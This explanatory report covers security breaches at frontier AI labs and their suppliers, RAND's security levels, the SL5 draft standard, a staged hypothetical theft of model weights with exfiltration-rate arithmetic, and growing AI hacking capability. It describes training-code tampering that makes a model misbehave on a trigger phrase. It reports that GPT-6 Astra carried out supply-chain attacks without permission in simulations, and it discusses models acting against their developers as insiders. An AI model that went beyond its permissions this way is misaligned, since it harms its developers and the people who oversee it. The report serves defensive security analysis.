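The deepest known intrusion into a lab through third-party software started with a picture. OpenAI runs a public discussion forum on Discourse, an open-source program. Three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, suspected that the forum might lead to more sensitive systems because people could log in to it with their OpenAI accounts. Using their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe breaking in on 25 July 2026. Their route had four stages:

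1. *The picture.* Discourse normally checked uploaded images with a tool that could not read HEIC, the format iPhones use. It passed those files to a second program, which relied on a third, libheif, to decode them.
2. *The forum.* libheif had a flaw that let a specially made image overwrite parts of the computer's memory. The researchers used it to run their own code on the forum's server.
3. *The accounts.* A mistake in OpenAI's login system then let them get from the forum into several employees' ChatGPT accounts.
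4. *The code.* An employee's account was connected to GitHub, the service where OpenAI keeps its source code. The researchers used the employee's copy of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to propose a change in the company's main internal repository.

The researchers proposed the change to prove they had access without reading anything sensitive. A colleague would normally have to approve the change before it was accepted. But a spy with the same access would have had little reason to propose anything, and could have tried to read the code instead. People who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* said the repository held "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. The researchers also thought the accounts might have given them access to other connected services.

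OpenAI learned of the problem when Hacktron reported it, about three hours after taking over the forum. OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI paid the researchers a reward, and quotes their claim that the whole intrusion took less than 72 hours. Deutscher dates these events to June, but Hacktron's own account and most other accounts date them to July.

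OpenAI might not have been able to prevent the first half of this by installing updates. The developers of libheif had already fixed the flaw, but Discourse was built on Debian, a widely used version of Linux, and Debian was still supplying older copies of libheif that had the flaw. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, compared Hacktron's account with the official security notices and found that the flaw had been public since 19 May. The fix had been available for longer, about a year by Deutscher's account, but it had not reached Debian because nobody had treated it as urgent for security, according to Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*. To know that it was exposed, OpenAI would have had to look through four layers of other people's software to an image decoder that few of its staff had probably heard of.

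The second half was OpenAI's responsibility. Trent argues that the login flaw mattered more than the image flaw, since breaking into a public forum does not by itself give anyone a company's source code. This seems right. Labs will keep running outside software with undiscovered flaws, but they can make sure that an intruder on a forum server can't use it to log in elsewhere as an employee. The SVR exploited the same kind of trust between systems when it forged login tokens in 2020.

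AI made the work faster. The researchers had a first version of the attack on 23 July, written with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It worked on their own copy of Discourse but failed on OpenAI's, which used a standard defence that moves data to unpredictable places in memory. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model quickly found a way round the defence. Trent points out that people still chose the target and worked out where the forum might lead. But a few years ago, this kind of job took a specialist in memory flaws days or weeks. Hacktron, a small startup, did it in less than three days with models that anyone could pay for.

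### Anthropic's sales, HR and IT software

In October 2026 another startup, Cathedral, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Four former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Anthropic runs a programme that lets outsiders test its systems and report flaws, and Cathedral says it followed the programme's rules.

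The *Washington Post* saw a draft of Cathedral's report and published the story on 26 October. The agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Cathedral says they reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal Slack messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Neither company has named the vendors or described the flaws.

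Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). It said Cathedral could not reach customers' conversations, Claude's answers, source code or model weights at any point. Its spokesperson told the *Post* that monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before the startup reported it, that Anthropic cut off the access the same day, and that there was no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

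The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it minimized its access to data, as good practice requires. An unnamed Trump administration official took Cathedral's side, telling the *Post* that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, China might not be far behind.

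Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security services, including to at least three federal agencies, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion, so breaking into a famous lab quickly was good advertising. Anthropic wants customers to trust it with their data. It is safest to rely on the points they agree on, which are that an outsider got into several internal systems through purchased software and that Anthropic's staff or tools detected at least part of the intrusion.

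According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying and failing to break into the lab's own software before the 12-hour intrusion. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* therefore treats the 12 hours as the length of the successful phase only. Anthropic offered the failed attempts as a sign of strength, and they are some evidence that its own software is well defended. They are also a small example of why supply-chain attacks are attractive, since Cathedral got in within a day once it turned to the suppliers.

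Anthropic's statement about monitoring is encouraging but incomplete. "Some" of the activity implies that the monitoring missed the rest, and "the same day" leaves unclear how long the agents had been inside before the first alert. Cathedral was also working under a disclosure programme, so it had less need to hide than the SVR, which took care to imitate each victim's normal traffic.

Outsiders cannot currently tell which IT system the agents reached, and that is the most useful detail to learn. Depending on the system, Cathedral's findings could be embarrassing or very dangerous. An HR database mainly holds information, though a spy could use it to choose employees to recruit or deceive. Some IT management products can install software on every laptop in a company, which would give an intruder roughly what Orion gave the SVR.

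### Breaches at the labs' suppliers

An outsider can also get a lab's information without entering the lab. In November 2025 a hacker broke into Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's API, the service that gives other companies' programs access to its models. Mixpanel noticed the intruder on 9 November, but by then the hacker had copied data about OpenAI's API customers, including names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details. OpenAI received the affected data from Mixpanel on 25 November, told the public the next day and stopped using the company. It said that its own systems were not involved and that the hacker had not obtained chats, passwords, payment details or the keys that customers' programs use to log in.

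The stolen data could help someone write a convincing phishing email to an OpenAI customer, but it would be of little use for getting into OpenAI. Still, OpenAI depended on a supplier for more than two weeks to find out what the thief had taken. The thief's identity is not public.

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. Programs that use it often hold login keys for several AI services, which makes it a rewarding target for credential-stealing malware. In March 2026 hackers published two tainted versions. They gained the access to do so by first tampering with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used on their own code. Security firms blamed TeamPCP, the group they later connected to the TanStack attack. The tainted versions were available for only a few hours before a developer noticed a problem and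 others confirmed it.

The clearest effect on frontier labs came through Mercor, a startup that hires experts to produce training data for them. Mercor confirmed the LiteLLM attack had affected it. *Wired* then reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its users' data. A lab's training tasks and marking instructions can show competitors what it is trying to teach its models and how, so they are among the more valuable things a supplier can lose. Nobody has published a full account of what the hackers took.

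In April 2026 outsiders gained access to a model itself, though not to its weights. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws, and let only selected organisations use it. MNP Digital's *Claude Mythos and the coming vulnerability tsunami* says that within about two weeks Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, reportedly by a small group on a private Discord channel. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said the group needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess", which apparently means that it used a contractor's access and guessed the model's web address.

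Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, a security company, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's publicity had made Mythos a prize for people who enjoy such contests. That suggests the outsiders were enthusiasts rather than spies. Using a model is also very different from holding its weights, because the lab can cut off a user but cannot recall a copy. Even so, Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it thought people could misuse the model to do harm, and the restriction was only as strong as the contractor's security.

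### How much the public record can show

The table puts the cases in order. Its last two columns matter most for judging them.

| Incident | Way in | Furthest point disclosed | Who raised the alarm | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Analytics supplier | Contact details of OpenAI's API customers | The supplier | Unknown |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Tainted package | Mercor, a supplier of training data | An outside developer | Criminals |
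| Axios, March 2026 | Tainted package | OpenAI's workflow for signing Mac apps | Outside researchers | North Korean group, according to Google |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Supplier's systems | Use of a restricted Anthropic model | Not established | Apparently enthusiasts |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Tainted packages | Some OpenAI repositories, with signing certificates | An outside researcher | Criminals |
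| Hacktron, July 2026 | Forum software | OpenAI's main code repository | The intruders | Researchers |
| Cathedral, October 2026 | Business software | Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems | Anthropic, in part, and the intruders | Researchers |

Outsiders raised the alarm in most of these cases, usually because the intruders were easy to notice. Anyone who downloaded a tainted package could examine it, and the researchers who got in told the labs what they had done. An intelligence service would try to keep its code out of public view and its access secret.

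The North Korean hackers are a partial exception, since they work for a state. But the Axios malware went to whoever installed the package, and there is no public evidence that the group wanted anything from OpenAI in particular. The case is evidence that a state's hackers can get code running inside a lab without targeting it, but it is weaker evidence of what they could do if they planned for it.

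Labs also have more reason to disclose some intrusions than others. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the TanStack incident, because it needed every Mac user to install an update. The data stolen in the Mixpanel incident belonged to customers. Hacktron and Cathedral wanted publicity for their findings. A spy who copied research code and left would create none of these pressures, and the lab might tell only the government or no one at all.

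This has happened at least once. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI, where employees discussed the company's technology. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The *New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the company stayed silent because no customer or partner data had been stolen and the hacker seemed to be a private individual with no government ties. The hacker is not thought to have reached training data or algorithms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, nevertheless thought the breach had implications for national security.

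No public evidence connects the 2023 breach at OpenAI to third-party software, but the breach shows how incomplete the public record may be. OpenAI's whole staff knew about it for about 15 months before it became public. An intrusion that the lab had not noticed would stay out of the record for longer.

A lab's statement that it found "no evidence" of theft is only as reliable as its logs and its search, and better logs or a more thorough search may later turn up evidence. Microsoft and SolarWinds both had to revise their first accounts of the SVR's intrusions. OpenAI's finding that the TanStack malware took only credentials is more convincing than most such claims, because OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm, other researchers had already worked out what the malware did, and the malware was not designed to evade a careful investigation.

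PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* covers intrusions in the opposite direction, in which models under evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems.

None of this is evidence that a foreign service is already inside a lab. There would be the same lack of reports if every attempt had failed, or if nobody had made a serious one. The record is also almost entirely about OpenAI and Anthropic. They may attract more attackers than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, outsiders may test them more, or they may disclose more, so the record is no reason to think the others are safer.

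The known cases show that outsiders needed few resources to get in. Three researchers at Hacktron, using a commercial AI model, reached OpenAI's main code repository through an image decoder in under 72 hours. The SVR spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before it shipped SUNBURST to anyone. An intelligence service willing to spend that long on a lab's suppliers would have a better chance of getting in than any of the intruders in the table, and it would have no reason to report a successful intrusion to the lab.

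## Could an equivalent operation steal a lab's model weights?

An operation like the SolarWinds intrusion could probably get into a frontier lab's business network. Stealing the model weights would be harder, because a careful lab keeps them on separate machines and the thief has to copy nearly all of a very large file. A tenth of a model's weights is practically useless to a spy, who could still learn something from one email in ten.

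### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, rates a lab's defences by the strongest attack they could probably withstand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, including 14 from frontier AI companies. They defined five levels:

| Level | Attack the lab should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
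| SL2 | A professional's opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state service | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND counts supply-chain attacks among the ways to steal weights. An attacker can compromise a product or service that a lab uses, or outside code that the lab builds into its own software. Much of RAND's urgent advice would also limit what a compromised supplier could reach. It told labs to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access them, and add layers of defence in case one fails. RAND thought labs could do most of this within about a year, but they had not fully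 done so by 2024.

RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary defences might take about five years.

### Where SolarWinds falls on the scale

The SVR is one of the leading state services, so the relevant RAND security level is either SL4 or SL5. In February 2021 Microsoft's Brad Smith guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation, which would match RAND's figure for SL5. But the hackers broke into about 100 organisations, which would be about ten engineers for each if they were divided evenly. Microsoft was also one of the victims, which gave it some reason to describe the attackers as overwhelming.

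The methods used against individual customers also suggest SL4. The hackers guessed passwords, used a commercial toolkit and forged login tokens with a technique that a security firm had published three years earlier. There is no public evidence that they recruited an insider, entered a building or tampered with hardware. A state that made one lab its top priority might do all three.

The Orion compromise is harder to place on the SL scale. The SVR spent more than a year inside SolarWinds and wrote a special tool for its build server, which would have been a lot of work for a single victim. But a supply-chain attack spreads that work over every customer worth spying on. SolarWinds was therefore an SL4 operation against each victim, with a better way in than such an operation would normally have. A lab at SL4 ought to withstand an equivalent operation, but a lab at SL3 might not.

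### What level have the labs reached?

Outside estimates of lab security are scarce, and the clearest one is getting old. In April 2025 the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario in which the leading lab, a fictional company meant to resemble the real ones, is at SL2 in early 2026.

The break-ins of 2026 offer some indirect evidence. Hacktron's three researchers reached OpenAI's main code repository in under three days, with far less effort than RAND expects from the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. But RAND's scale is about the security of model weights, which a lab may guard much better than its source code. The intrusion shows that part of OpenAI's network was below SL3 in July 2026, but it doesn't show the level of the machines that held the weights.

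### Which attackers the labs' policies cover

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers it does not claim to stop. Its report on the ASL-3 protections it introduced in May 2025 lists supply-chain attacks, including tampered software libraries and development tools, among six routes to the weights that it considered. But the report puts "nation-state attackers" and "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors" out of scope, categories that include the SVR's group, APT29.

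Anthropic's policy at the time set a slightly different requirement. The protections had to stop state programmes that used broad, untargeted methods, but not those that "specifically target us". An attack like SolarWinds would begin as the first kind and become the second. The lab would receive the backdoor along with thousands of other customers, and the hackers would then select the lab and continue the attack by hand.

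Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected tests to confirm that stealing the model would add little to the harm they could already do. That reasoning weakens as models improve. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate the work of top research teams. For less dangerous models, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates.

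Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 on its own. It argues that if one careful lab paused to improve its defences while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace. It does firmly commit to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic hopes that these will keep the weights "highly protected against most attackers". The SVR is not a typical attacker, so Anthropic has not publicly claimed that it could stop a SolarWinds-style operation.

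Other labs have framed their policies differently. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security levels from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do. OpenAI also ties security to capability. It said it had scaled up its testing of security controls before releasing GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability was "Critical", the top category on its scale. Such recommendations and announcements are weaker evidence than a test by outsiders because they don't show what a lab has built.

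### What the SL5 standard requires of outside software

The most detailed public plan for resisting a determined state is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues in the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The version 0.1 draft covers only the measures labs must start preparing years ahead. The group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

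The draft puts model development on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. Inside it, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves" with stricter rules:

- No program may run in an enclave unless the lab has tested, signed and approved it.
- Nobody may write and run code interactively there.
- The AI chips must check the signature on every program they run.
- Hardware must cap how much data can leave the enclave, so that the cap holds even if an intruder controls the software.

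Researchers can still test less thoroughly reviewed code on the wider air-gapped network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

These rules would have kept Orion out of the enclave unless the lab had decided it needed the program there. If the lab had approved Orion, testing might not have caught SUNBURST, which its makers had designed to evade tests. The lab could then have signed the tainted program itself, as SolarWinds did. But the air gap would have protected the weights by preventing SUNBURST from contacting the hackers.

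The draft's supplier rules concentrate on hardware. Labs must keep an inventory of suppliers, assess them continuously, pass the same requirements down to subcontractors and inspect critical parts for tampering. They must also encrypt links between sites with two devices in series from different manufacturers, so that one compromised supplier cannot expose the traffic. The draft contains much less about examining a commercial program that arrives compiled and signed, and it does not require vendors to compare independent builds. Later versions may fill this gap, since Thiergart and colleagues plan to add many more controls.

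One rule is that AI chips must accept only firmware, the basic software built into a device, that the manufacturer has signed. According to the draft, firmware implements all of the chip's other protections. If a state tampered with firmware at the manufacturer before it was signed, every chip would accept it. The lab would again depend on its supplier's build server, as SolarWinds' customers did.

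Outside data, including code that AI models will read, also has to enter the network. The lab must hold it in a separate area and screen it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### The attack on an imaginary lab

Suppose a lab uses a commercial tool to monitor its laptops and servers, and keeps its weights on a separate group of machines that isn't air-gapped. An operation like SolarWinds would have to get through five stages to steal the weights.

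1. *The vendor's tool.* Hackers add a backdoor to an update, and the vendor signs and ships it. The vendor's checks have to fail first. The lab's signature check would not help, because the signature is genuine. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its devices, which it says stops less sophisticated malware, but a lab would normally have approved its own monitoring tool.

2. *The business network.* The backdoor has to receive commands. Either the firewall lets the tool contact an unknown address, or the hackers send commands through a connection the lab has already approved. The second is easier if the vendor runs the tool from its own cloud, as many now do, because the lab cannot block that connection without disabling the tool. The lab's security staff then have to miss what the hackers do next, or treat it as an isolated fault.

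3. *The identity systems.* The hackers steal an administrator's credentials or the key that signs login tokens. This gets them closer to the weights only if the machines holding them trust the same login system as the company's email. A lab that gives those machines a separate login system, with separate administrators, forces the hackers to start again.

4. *The machines that hold the weights.* At Anthropic, an employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Hackers could try to deceive the second person. They could also avoid asking, because the software that runs a model has to read the weights all day without a human approving each request. To use that route, they would have to get their own code onto the machines, so the lab's code review and its rules about who can install software would have to fail.

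5. *The way out.* The hackers have to send the weights to a computer they control. Limits on outbound traffic must be missing or too generous, and nobody must act on an alert in time.

If each of these five barriers had a 50% chance of failing, independently of the others, the hackers would succeed about 3% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why labs use several barriers and why it matters that they are separate. If one stolen administrator account opened the second, third and fourth barriers together, the chance of success would rise to about 12%.

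The worst case is that the lab has installed the same monitoring tool on the machines that hold the weights. The hackers would then reach the fourth stage with the first update. A lab can check for this with little effort by listing every outside program on those machines and asking what each could do if its vendor turned hostile.

Even there, a well-designed chip could keep the weights out of reach by decrypting them only inside the chip itself. RAND recommended a version of this, called confidential computing, in 2024, but current products do not fully provide it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the host computer's main processor, and that manufacturers do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks.

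### How long would the copying take?

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and the lab stores each in two bytes. The whole model then takes up two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). The time needed to copy it depends on how fast data can leave:

| Outbound rate | Time to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 GB a day | 20 days |
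| 10 GB a day | 200 days |
| 1 GB a day | 2,000 days, or about five and a half years |

An ordinary fast office connection can carry 1 gigabit a second, so a thief could copy the model overnight from a lab that doesn't limit outgoing data. With a limit of 10 GB a day, the theft would take 200 days, which is still less than the nine months that the tainted Orion release went undetected. With a limit of 1 GB a day, it would take more than five years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

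A thief could shorten these times by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the model shrinks to 500 GB and loses some quality. Copying it would take 50 days at 10 GB a day, or 500 days at 1 GB a day. A lab should therefore base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing.

Popular models also have to send out a lot of legitimate data. If a service writes 500 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one) at four bytes each, its answers alone would come to 2 TB a day, as much as the weights. A limit of 1 GB a day for the whole service would shut it down.

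The lab could instead limit each group of machines separately. If 1,000 groups each held a copy of the model and shared the work equally, each would send out 2 GB of answers a day. Hackers who controlled one group would need 1,000 days to copy the model, even if that group stopped answering customers. But a tainted tool might be running on every group, and if it added 1% to each group's traffic, the hackers could collect the whole model in 100 days.

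Catching stolen data hidden among a model's answers would require more than counting bytes. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether its models' answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic says the prototype is meant to confirm that nobody has interfered with the answers, but a check like this could also expose the hidden data.

In 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and said it expected to tighten them until stealing the weights unnoticed became very difficult. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a limit, because the right one depends on the model's size and how long the lab expects an intruder to stay hidden.

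### Why labs might fail

Speed and security conflict in a lab because researchers want to try new tools the day they appear, and each tool brings in other people's code. In a keynote to the NDSS security conference, Enck (2026) said that software projects typically depend on tens to hundreds of outside packages, directly or indirectly. Most are open source, and their developers usually have no contract with the people who use them, so a lab cannot impose on a volunteer the requirements it might set for a supplier such as Nvidia.

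The weights are also in constant use, so a lab can't lock them away. It has to load them onto thousands of chips, serve customers with them and let researchers study and retrain them. Each program involved could give an attacker a way to reach the weights.

The timetable is just as worrying, because stronger security may arrive after it is needed. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, which would make the weights far more valuable to a state. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 security in 2028 or 2029. In May 2026 Anthropic said that early discussions had left it "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

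Until then, labs may also underestimate who is interested in them. In an earlier version of its roadmap, Anthropic wrote that it "may, at some point in the future" become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. The SVR broke into FireEye and Microsoft in 2020, partly to get information and code that could help it in other operations. At least one state service has probably already taken a serious interest in Anthropic.

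### Why weights are easier to isolate than email

Even a small part of an agency's email is valuable. Email has to reach every employee, on laptops and phones, and travel to and from the outside world, so no agency could have cut it off from the internet in 2020 and kept working normally.

A model's customers need only its answers, and very few employees need to read its weights in full. RAND noted that most uses would work through restricted interfaces, which let a program run the model without letting anyone copy it. A lab could therefore put the weights behind a barrier that passes short questions in and short answers out, while its staff kept using ordinary email and outside software on the other side.

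The size of model weights also helps the lab, because a limit on outbound traffic that slows the theft of 2 TB to several years works even if the lab never discovers the intruder. The SVR's hackers could send out a useful password in a single message, which no practical traffic limit would have stopped.

By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security rules, including air-gapped operation, to measure how much the rules would slow its staff down. It also plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The prototype and the plan are more encouraging than the company's doubts in May, but the prototype does not protect the models the company uses today. Anthropic had also not given the same attention to physical security.

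For now, the pessimists have better evidence about labs' current security, while the optimists have better evidence about how secure labs could become. No known obstacle prevents a lab from isolating the weights of a model that only its own researchers use. Isolating the weights is harder when millions of customers use the model, because some connection to the internet has to remain.

### Research secrets and tampered training code

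A thief may not need the weights, because a lab's research notes and training code might help a rival with enough chips build a similar model. RAND observed that a model's design is so much smaller than its weights that an engineer could memorize it. Even if a lab limited outgoing data to 1 GB a day, a thief could take most of its important documents within hours. Research secrets therefore resemble the email that the SVR stole, and labs will find them about as hard to protect.

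An intruder could alter a model instead of stealing it. A program like SUNSPOT could swap a file of training code just as training began. The resulting model might behave normally until it encountered a particular phrase. Limits on outbound data would not prevent this, because the intruder would not need to send anything out. Clean build machines, signed training code and tests of the finished model would be better defences. The SL5 draft treats tampering as a separate threat, but a lab that only wanted to prevent theft could meet some of the draft's building requirements in a weaker form.

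### How AI hacking changes attack and defence

RAND measures attackers by their people, time and money, and AI reduces the need for all three. A lab could therefore fall on RAND's scale even if its defenses stayed the same, because smaller groups could carry out attacks that once required a state.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the clearest recent evidence. The institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers had reviewed its security and not deliberately planted a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's model broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

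The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still said organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

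Progress has been fast. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an older test, a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. The security company Irregular tests models against real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for OpenAI's previous model, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. A well-defended group of machines holding weights may be closer in difficulty to the "Elite" challenges than to Zero Energy.

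In the imaginary lab, AI would help most in the middle stages, where hackers move between machines and collect credentials. This took the SVR's hackers weeks or months in 2020. If a model can do it in an afternoon, an alert that staff read the next morning comes too late. AI cannot speed up the last stage, copying the weights out, in the same way. If hardware limits outbound data to 1 GB a day, copying 2 TB takes more than five years. Such limits therefore matter more as the other defences become easier to beat.

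The SVR appears to be using AI already. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a Russian-speaking operator who spied on Ukrainian and European government targets. Anthropic's attribution was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, another name for the SVR's group. The operator used AI to check whether security products had detected the malware and then to rebuild it automatically until it got past them. A model can now do much of the work that the hackers did in 2020 to prepare separate tools for each machine. In its September report, Anthropic (2026) argued that the greater danger is attackers working faster and against more targets with fewer resources, rather than AI producing new exploits in bulk.

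Safeguards on commercial models will not keep these abilities from states for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best commercial ones at hacking in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the latest jumps in hacking ability as quickly.

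AI models also help defenders, especially frontier labs, which can use their best models before anyone else. FireEye needed scarce specialists to decompile Orion in 2020, but a lab could now have a model decompile every vendor update and look for code that doesn't belong. This would address a weakness of code signatures, which don't show whether an update was tampered with before it was signed. But a state could test its backdoor against a similar model and revise it until the model no longer flagged it.

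The lab would also have to trust the model doing the inspection. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission in simulations, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that acts against its developer as a kind of insider, but their first draft does not yet include defences designed for that threat.
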